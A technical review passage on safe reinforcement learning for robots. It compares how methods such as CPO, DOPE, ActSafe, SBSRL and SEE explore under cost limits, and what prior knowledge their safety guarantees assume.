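Suppose the best policy spends 10% of its time in a doorway and 0.1% of training episodes start there. Then D is at least 100. For the simplest method analysed, the bound on the number of updates grows with D², so it is at least 10,000 times its value at D = 1. If no episode starts in the doorway, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

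In the corridor, every episode starts at the first junction, so D is infinite. If episodes started evenly across all 20 junctions, D would be at most 20. A robot that starts at the last junction succeeds half the time, so it soon learns that turn. It can then learn the turn one junction earlier from episodes that start there, and so on back to the entrance.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that first-order methods, which follow the gradient, can't avoid this dependence on coverage, even with exact gradients. Making the policy more random doesn't remove the dependence either. They analyse a version that uses a log barrier, unrelated to safety, to keep every action's probability away from zero, and its bound still contains D².

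The natural policy gradient seems to avoid the exploration problem. It adjusts each step for how strongly the weights affect behaviour, as TRPO and CPO do with their matrix H. With exact gradients and a separate weight for each state-action pair, it gets within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the starting states. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is 20,000 updates.

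It can do this because an exact update uses the advantage of every action in every state, including states the robot hardly ever reaches. In practice, a learner has to estimate advantages from its data. Agarwal and colleagues' bound for estimated advantages again contains factors that compare the best policy's states with the states in the data. CPO uses estimated advantages, so the stronger result doesn't apply to it.

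Wendl and colleagues are therefore right that such methods often need assumptions about where episodes begin. But policy-gradient learning in general has this weakness, with or without restricted updates.

Ni and Kamgarpour make the assumption about the policy instead of the starting states. Relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy requires changes to the weights to have a minimum effect, given by a positive number μ_F. This number is a lower limit on the non-zero eigenvalues of a matrix averaged over the states that the current policy visits.

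The corridor meets this condition, but with a μ_F too small for the condition to be useful. An untrained robot reaches the last junction in about one episode in 524,000. A choice between two equally likely turns contributes a quarter of that frequency to the matrix, so μ_F is less than 1/2,000,000. The bound on how far a policy is from the best one includes the size of the gradient divided by μ_F, so with μ_F this small, even a tiny gradient is no evidence of a good policy.

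A small μ_F also requires far more data. The final error includes a term proportional to ε/μ_F, so if μ_F halves, ε has to halve too to keep the same final accuracy. The number of samples is proportional to ε⁻⁶/μ_F, so halving both multiplies it by 128.

Restricting the weights so that some randomness always remains limits how often the robot can succeed in the corridor. If it must keep a 5% chance of a wrong turn at each junction, the best allowed policy succeeds only 36% of the time. The restriction also doesn't help an untrained robot reach the last junction more often.

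Their other condition, bounded transfer error, also concerns coverage. A policy with a separate weight for every state and action has zero transfer error, but coverage then depends entirely on μ_F. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that a small μ_F means less exploration and can keep the algorithm from reaching the best policy.

### Guarantees for small problems

If a problem has few states and actions, a learner can count how often it has tried each action in each state and look for gaps. These counts make it possible to prove, without assuming coverage, that the learner explores enough.

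OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, uses optimism alone. It considers every model that fits the data and runs the policy that would do best under the most favourable one. In the example with three policies, it would run C in the first episode, because a cost of 0.2 is possible. If C's true cost were over budget, the robot would exceed the budget until the data ruled out the favourable models, so OptCMDP is not safe during training. It does find good policies, and Efroni and colleagues prove that its total violations grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so the average violation shrinks towards zero.

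Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, add pessimism about cost. Their algorithm starts from a baseline policy whose cost is known and below the budget. Before each later episode, it does three things:

1. It adds a penalty to the cost of any action it has rarely tried, so that a policy that passes the test is feasible in the real environment.
2. It adds a bonus to the reward of the same actions.
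3. It picks the best policy under the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data.

The bonus solves the problem of the three policies. If the learner has rarely tried the actions in B, their bonus can easily outweigh A's advantage of 1, so the learner runs B and discovers that C is safe. With high probability, DOPE runs only feasible policies, and its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

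The balance between pessimism and optimism affects how much an algorithm explores. OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm, had a similar guarantee and used a reward bonus, but it was not optimistic about transitions. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, they found it so pessimistic that it chose the baseline policy for long stretches. Even an algorithm designed to explore can therefore keep running A.

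In one test, a wireless station sends video to a device that can store up to 20 packets. A fast service delivers a packet 90% of the time and a slow one 10%. The aim is to keep the store from running empty over ten steps while using the fast service no more than five times on average. The baseline used it once on average. Over 20 runs, DOPE's regret eventually levelled off towards a square-root curve, while OptPess-LP's was still rising linearly. Neither exceeded the limit on the fast service, but OptCMDP, which learned fastest, exceeded it substantially.

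DOPE also begins by repeating its baseline, because the penalties are at first so large that even the baseline, which is known to be safe, can fail the test. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula for the length of this phase gives about 550,000 episodes for the video task, which has 21 states. The length grows with the square of the number of states. A robot with four sensor readings, each divided into ten bands, has 10,000 states, which would make the phase more than 200,000 times as long. Deep learning methods need another way to measure uncertainty, such as the disagreement between neural networks that ActSafe uses.

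### ActSafe's tests with rare rewards

The most direct experiments on exploration at larger scale come from As and colleagues. They changed the rewards in three Safety Gym tasks so that the robot got less guidance:

| Task | Original reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | Progress towards the goal, plus a bonus for arriving | Progress counts only within 0.45 of the goal, plus the bonus |
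| Press a button | Progress towards the button, plus a bonus within 0.3 of it | Only a bonus, within 0.1 of the button |
| Push a box | Progress towards the box and of the box towards the goal, plus a bonus | The robot's progress towards the box counts only within 0.5 of it |

ActSafe earned substantially more reward on all three tasks than a greedy version that collected data only in pursuit of that reward. ActSafe exceeded the cost limit only once, on the goal task.

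Another test used a cart that had to swing a pole upright while staying near the centre of its track. The learner earned a reward only when the pole was up and the cart was centred, and it received a penalty for large actions. A learner that never reaches the reward receives only the penalty, so it learns to do very little.

This test compared ActSafe with three alternatives. The greedy learner pursued the task's reward, the uniform learner explored with completely random actions, and the optimistic learner added a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. Only ActSafe and the optimistic learner found useful policies, and ActSafe's was better. The uniform learner was free to behave unsafely at first but didn't collect enough data for a good model.

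These results are strong evidence that a greedy learner can fail when it lacks a signal, but weaker evidence about what happens when it lacks a proof that policies are feasible. In these experiments, As and colleagues made the rewards hard to find, but they did not measure how many policies each learner could show to be feasible. ActSafe may have beaten the optimistic learner because it expanded its safe set, or because a phase of pure exploration searched more widely than a bonus did.

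The tests are also indirect evidence about the three families, because none of the alternatives was CPO, IPO or a Lyapunov method. The greedy learner was ActSafe without its exploration phase, and it used the same kind of learned model. CPO has no such model and relies on random variation, so it would probably struggle too, but that is an inference. A direct test would be to give CPO a bonus for uncertainty, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether it finds better policies.

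A safety limit can also speed up exploration. On the cart task, As and colleagues compared ActSafe with OPAX, which explores actively without a limit. ActSafe had learned the task after 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe reached the rewarding states sooner because it had a smaller region to search. The limit helped here because it kept the cart near the centre, where it had to be to earn the reward. A limit that kept the robot away from the reward would slow learning.

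### When seeking reward is informative enough

A defender of ordinary training can reply that designers rarely leave a robot with a reward as sparse as the corridor's. They shape the reward, for example by giving the robot some for each bit of progress. They also vary the starting conditions, as Safety Gym does when it rearranges the hazards before every episode. So even a robot that always seeks reward sees many different situations.

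The results on the original Safety Gym tasks fit this reply. LAMBDA earned slightly higher returns than ActSafe there without a separate phase for expanding the safe set, which shows that these tasks give a learner enough signal. But LAMBDA also violated the limit much more than ActSafe, so the results don't show that a safe learner can do without active exploration.

Even Vignola and colleagues, who are among the critics, found that SBSRL's exploration constraint made little difference in the first episode of a task where a pendulum had to swing upright, because the reward-seeking policy already gathered enough information. Early in training almost everything is new, so a robot can learn a lot just by attempting its task.

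In the same test, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three and five episodes on pure exploration. So exploring first can waste time if the task itself leads to useful data. However, the experiment covered only one small task with five seeds. It also doesn't show that a purely greedy learner would have done as well, because SBSRL could still force exploration in later episodes.

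Shaping and varied starts work best when the learner lacks a reward signal. If the corridor robot earned 0.05 for each correct turn, it would get useful feedback from its first episode. When the learner instead lacks proof of safety, more information about reward does not help. It already knows that C earns 10, and a bonus for progress towards C would not narrow the range of possible costs. A designer could reward the robot for running B, but would have to know in advance that B is informative.

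Varied starting states can help with both problems, since a robot that starts near an unfamiliar area will collect data there. Agarwal and colleagues show that for some types of policy, a designer can choose good starting states from the features that describe them, without knowing the best policy. Varying the starting state is easy in a simulator, but someone has to place a real robot in each position, and some positions may be dangerous if the policy has no experience there.

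### A cheaper remedy near the limit

Some exploration problems come from the safety mechanism itself, and an engineer can fix these without adding a model of uncertainty. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a problem in ATACOM, a safety layer that adjusts a robot's actions near a limit. ATACOM scales down motion away from the limit as well as towards it, so a robot that gets close tends to stay there.

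ATACOM-DC first predicts whether an action would bring the robot closer to the limit. If so, it scales the action down as the original layer does. If not, it ignores that limit. Suppose a drone near a wall is told to move at 1 metre per second, and the original layer cuts its speed to a fifth. Backing away by one metre would then take five seconds. With ATACOM-DC it takes one second, and the drone still approaches the wall as slowly as before.

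Magliano and colleagues tested the change on two simulated air-hockey robots and a drone following a moving target, using 15 random seeds. The robots learned faster and generally performed better by the end of training. Violations were mostly similar or lower, except in the first stage of training, when the looser rule allowed more movement. In a version that had to learn the limits from data, the change helped when the robot controlled its speed but had no clear effect when it controlled its acceleration.

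ATACOM-DC makes ordinary exploration less wasteful, provided the designer can supply a model of the robot's motion and formulas for its limits, or the learner can estimate the limits from data. It doesn't choose which data to collect, so it would not lead a learner to run B three times or guide a robot through 20 junctions. It doesn't belong to any of the three families, and the fault it corrects is not common to all safety layers. Chow and colleagues' action projection already leaves an action unchanged if its predicted cost fits within the slack, so it doesn't hold back a robot that is moving to safety.

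## What must be known before learning starts

A robot that knows nothing about its surroundings cannot learn safely, because any movement might be harmful. Ensuring safety without prior knowledge is unrealistic, according to As and colleagues. Every safety proof described so far assumes some prior knowledge. The methods differ in what they assume, and their experiments often started from something other than what the proofs require.

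### What the proofs require

| Method | Starting policy | Constants known in advance | Model and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Feasible | None | No model, but exact cost measurements |
| Lyapunov (2018) | Feasible | None | Exact knowledge of how the environment responds |
| LB-SGD | Feasible with a margin | M (how sharply the cost can bend) and the size of the noise | No model, but many episodes per policy |
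| ActSafe | At least one feasible policy | B, the noise, and how fast costs and next states can change | Calibrated model |
| SOOPER | Feasible under every initial model, and never costlier than the best policy from any state | As for ActSafe, plus how fast rewards can change | Calibrated model |
| SBSRL | Feasible with a margin under every initial model | B and the noise | Initial guess of the dynamics, with many random variations |

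B limits how far the true environment can differ from the learner's initial guess.

CPO assumes the least about the environment, but its guarantee is also the weakest, since its worst-case bound rules out almost nothing. LB-SGD gives a stronger guarantee without a model. Usmanova and colleagues count not needing a model as an advantage over safe Bayesian optimisation, which needs a suitable statistical model of the cost before it starts. But LB-SGD needs a value for M, which depends on how the robot's surroundings respond to a change in the network's weights, and the robot has not learned that yet. If the guess for M is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL have the same weakness with B.

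### What the experiments used

| Method | Starting policy | Data or training before safety counted |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Usually an untrained network | None |
| Lyapunov (2018, neural networks) | Randomised policy | None |
| LB-SGD | Policy trained on an easier task | The training on the easier task |
| ActSafe (camera images) | No safe policy supplied | 200,000 steps |
| SOOPER | Policy from a simulator or recorded data | Simulator training, or up to 2 million recorded steps |
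| SBSRL (neural networks) | Policy and model trained on recorded data | 25,000 steps for the race car |

ActSafe's warm-up lasts 200 full episodes, or 4% of a 5-million-step training run. If the robot spent 50 steps of each episode in hazards, twice the budget, it would collect 10,000 unsafe steps before anyone started to check the limit. As and colleagues defend the warm-up as realistic because engineers can often collect some data under supervision. For example, a factory could fence off its robot arm for a day. But supervision only helps if the danger is to bystanders, since a fence doesn't stop a robot from damaging itself.

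In any case, ActSafe's safety record in these tests begins only at step 200,001.

Learning from recorded data can also require a safe policy, because the data must first be collected. For the simulated benchmarks, Vignola and colleagues prepared SBSRL with data from a policy they describe as potentially unsafe. For the race car, they used 25,000 steps from a safe policy, or about seven minutes of driving at 60 commands a second. That is a modest amount of data to collect if a safe policy for the car already exists.

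### Calibrated uncertainty

A calibrated model has to be right about its own errors everywhere, including places the robot has never visited. For a Gaussian process, Vignola and colleagues give a formula for how many standard deviations the learner must allow on either side of each prediction:

β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(n/δ))).

Here n is the number of state variables, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and γ measures how much the data could reveal about the environment. With B = 2, n = 4, δ = 0.05 and γ = 10, β is about 7.5. The proof holds only if the designer has chosen B and the statistical model correctly.

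Neural networks have no such formula, so the practical versions rely on how much the predictions of several networks differ. Suppose five networks predict that a car will stop after 98, 100, 100, 101 and 101 cm. The standard deviation of these predictions is about 1.1 cm. If the car stops after 120 cm, the error is about 18 standard deviations, and even a margin of 7.5 standard deviations would not cover it. The networks learn from the same data, so they can all make similar wrong predictions.

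The methods that As and colleagues point to recalibrate a network's uncertainty by comparing its predictions with measured outcomes, so they work best in places the robot has already been. Wendl and colleagues report that the disagreement was reliable in their experiments, and SOOPER's safety record on the race car supports them, though that record covers only one car on one course.

SBSRL replaces the margin with random models, and its proof requires one of them to be extremely close to the truth. The permitted distance is less than

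(noise × starting margin) / (√n × T² × highest cost per step),

where T is the episode length. With noise of 0.1, a starting margin of 10, four state variables, 1,000 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, the distance is 0.0000005. A draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 lands that close to its centre about four times in ten million, and the model has to be that close in all four variables at every point. The minimum of 8,900 models, which ignored this requirement, then grows to more than 10²⁹.

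The main experiments used 30 Gaussian process models, a number chosen to match ActSafe's computing requirements, and five neural networks. The theorem does not apply to so few models, so only the experiments support SBSRL's good safety record.

### Resets between episodes

All six methods learn in episodes, so something has to return the robot to a starting position after each one. A simulator does this instantly. On a real robot, a 10-million-step benchmark with 1,000-step episodes would need 10,000 resets, which would take about a week at one minute each. SBSRL's race car needed 75 resets per training run. The cost budget doesn't cover what happens while a person or a second controller moves the robot back.

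Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that manual resets are difficult in practice, and Wendl and colleagues list learning from one continuous run as an open problem. Without resets, the next trial starts from whatever state a mistake left the system in.

### Safe policies with no safe path between them

Even a learner that explores perfectly may miss the best safe policy. Suppose a car has to pass a tyre, and a single setting, x, controls how far left (negative) or right (positive) it drives. The budget is 25.

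| x | Expected cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 20 | 12 |
| 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 5 | 16 |

The learner knows at the start that x = −1 is safe. It can move towards −0.5 in small steps and learn the cost of every setting on the left exactly. It then has to stop, because the settings between the left and the right hit the tyre. The guarantees for ActSafe and SBSRL compare the final policy with the best one on the left, which earns about 12, whereas the best feasible policy earns 18.

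The safety margin also affects which regions are connected. If the highest cost on the way between two regions were 24.5, a learner that must keep a margin of 1 could not cross, but a learner with a margin of 0.3 could. Vignola and colleagues note that smaller margins can merge regions. SBSRL can use a smaller margin if its model is more accurate and it draws more random models.

In practice a learner may not have to cross. If its model learns on the left how the car steers, it may predict that x = 0.5 is safe. The practical version of ActSafe would then accept that policy.

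SOOPER's guarantee also covers states to the right of the tyre, because its prior policy must be able to take over safely from any state.

The definition of safety also has a loophole. A learner could draw its policy at random before each episode, using x = −1 about 98% of the time and an untested setting otherwise. Even if the untested setting cost 1,000, the maximum for a 1,000-step episode, the expected cost would be about 25. This mixture is therefore feasible, although one episode in 50 could be a disaster, a risk few factory managers would accept. ActSafe's and SBSRL's theorems exclude it because they cover only policies that choose a definite action in each state.

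### How much knowledge is enough

Yang and colleagues, who proved that safe exploration needs some assumption of continuity, also studied where it stops. Their 2026 algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), deals with a stricter problem than a CMDP, in which the robot must never enter an unsafe state. For each state and action, SEE keeps a list of next states that it considers possible. It repeats two steps:

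1. Find the largest set of states and actions from which the robot can stay safe, whichever of the possible next states occurs.
2. Explore that whole set, then use the results to cross out possibilities outside it.

Crossing out relies on a constant, L, which limits how far apart two next states can be when the states and actions that led to them are close together. Reducing the model error enlarges the safe set, which yields data that reduce the error further. The process ends at an equilibrium, where neither can improve the other. The model may then still be uncertain outside the safe set, and the robot has no safe way to find out more.

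Yang and colleagues tested SEE on a simple simulated system in which each action changes an object's speed. The true value of L was 1.73. They gave SEE exact information about a small area around the resting point, and varied both the size of that area and the assumed value of L.

| Radius of the known area (states) | Assumed L | Share of the largest possible safe set that SEE found |
|---|---|---|
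| 0 | 1.73 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.44% |
| 2 | 1.73 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.84% |

Overestimating L by 10% did no lasting harm, but overestimating it by 16% stopped exploration almost at once. Underestimating L is worse, because SEE could then rule out what really happens. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value of L and lowering it until exploration works, without going below the true value, but this is hard to do when the true value is unknown.

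The grid probably explains part of the sharp drop at L = 2. Positions and speeds were whole numbers, so raising L from 1.73 to 1.99 allows no extra next states for neighbouring points, while raising it to 2 allows several more. In a continuous system, the decline might be more gradual. On a pendulum task, SEE found only about half of the largest possible safe set at its default settings, and about a tenth when the initial model was less accurate.

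These problems are tiny, but they show that a learner can need a minimum amount of prior knowledge. With less, it stays safe but learns almost nothing, however carefully it chooses its data.

### Never leaving known safe behaviour

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) replaces active exploration with a fixed behaviour policy that is assumed never to enter an unsafe state. The robot runs only this policy during training. Engineers can build it from an existing controller or recordings that contain only safe behaviour. It doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to be random enough to try different actions.

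The algorithm learns the action values Q(s, a) from these data, then forms a new policy:

π(a|s) is proportional to π_b(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

Here π_b is the behaviour policy and λ sets how closely the new policy follows it. Suppose π_b turns left 99% of the time and right 1%, with action values of 1 for left and 3 for right. With λ = 1, the new policy turns right about 7% of the time, and with λ = 0.5 about 36%. If π_b never turned right, the learner would have no data on what happens after a right turn.

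Lim and colleagues tested this on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid with holes, and on a cart balancing a pole. On FrozenLake, the new policy did better than the behaviour policy. On the cart task, it learned reliably in most settings but did poorly in two. They attribute the poor results to an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy.

In this method, safety during training depends entirely on the behaviour policy. Lim and colleagues call the assumption that this policy stays safe "primarily conceptual" and allow for a small chance of unsafe states in practice. The method also cannot expand its safe set. In the tyre example, if the behaviour policy always passed on the left, the method would never find the better route on the right.

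### Training in a simulator

A simpler answer is to train in a simulator. A simulated crash harms nobody, so on this view only the final policy has to be safe, and safety violations by CPO or a primal-dual method during training don't matter. Yang and colleagues accept this where engineers have a high-fidelity simulator or a massive set of recorded data, but add that perfect simulators are rare in robotics and driving, where the physics is complex.

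The evidence on transfer to real systems is mixed. Chow and colleagues' policy for the Fetch robot transferred well apart from an unexpected wobble. SOOPER's simulator-trained policy for a race car was safe on the real track, but further training there roughly doubled its reward, so the simulator was good enough for safety but not for performance.

Continued training can also make a policy break the limit. Wendl and colleagues write that engineers would normally use CRPO or a primal-dual method to fine-tune a policy trained in a simulator, but neither guarantees safety during fine-tuning.

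Engineers often train a policy in many simulators with different physics, so that it can cope with whatever the real robot is like. This is practical, but the resulting policies can still be unsafe. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) builds uncertainty about the gap between simulation and reality into the cost limit, which makes the policy more cautious where the gap could matter. The policy stayed safe on two real robotic platforms without any training on them, so safe exploration may be unnecessary for tasks like these.

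SPiDR still depends on a good estimate of the gap. Wendl and colleagues describe a simulator as a prediction with an error limit, which makes it prior knowledge like any other. Suppose a simulator predicts that a car needs 100 cm to stop, and engineers allow for an error of 20 cm. A policy that brakes 120 cm before a wall is safe under every model they consider. If the real floor is slippery and the car needs 130 cm, it hits the wall, even though it always stopped in time in simulation. The engineers can check the error limit only by running the real car, and those runs have to be safe too.

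### A test of starting knowledge

A useful experiment would give every method the same knowledge and vary the amount. One group of runs would start with only a safe policy, another would add 25,000 recorded steps, and a third would add a simulator with a known error. The experimenters would count every unsafe step, including those in the warm-up and the recorded data. They would also repeat the runs with B, M and the simulator's error limit set too low, because designers will sometimes underestimate them.

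The tasks should include one with two separate safe routes, where the robot does not start on the better one. The comparison should also include a policy trained in the simulator with SPiDR and then left unchanged. The last stage should run on a real robot, and the count should include resets.

If CPO or LB-SGD matched ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL on both safety and return when given the same data, the extra assumptions behind active exploration would bring no benefit on those tasks. If the unchanged SPiDR policy matched them all, the robot would not need to learn after deployment. The case for active exploration would be strongest if its advantage grew as the starting knowledge shrank, and if that advantage persisted when the constants were guessed wrong.
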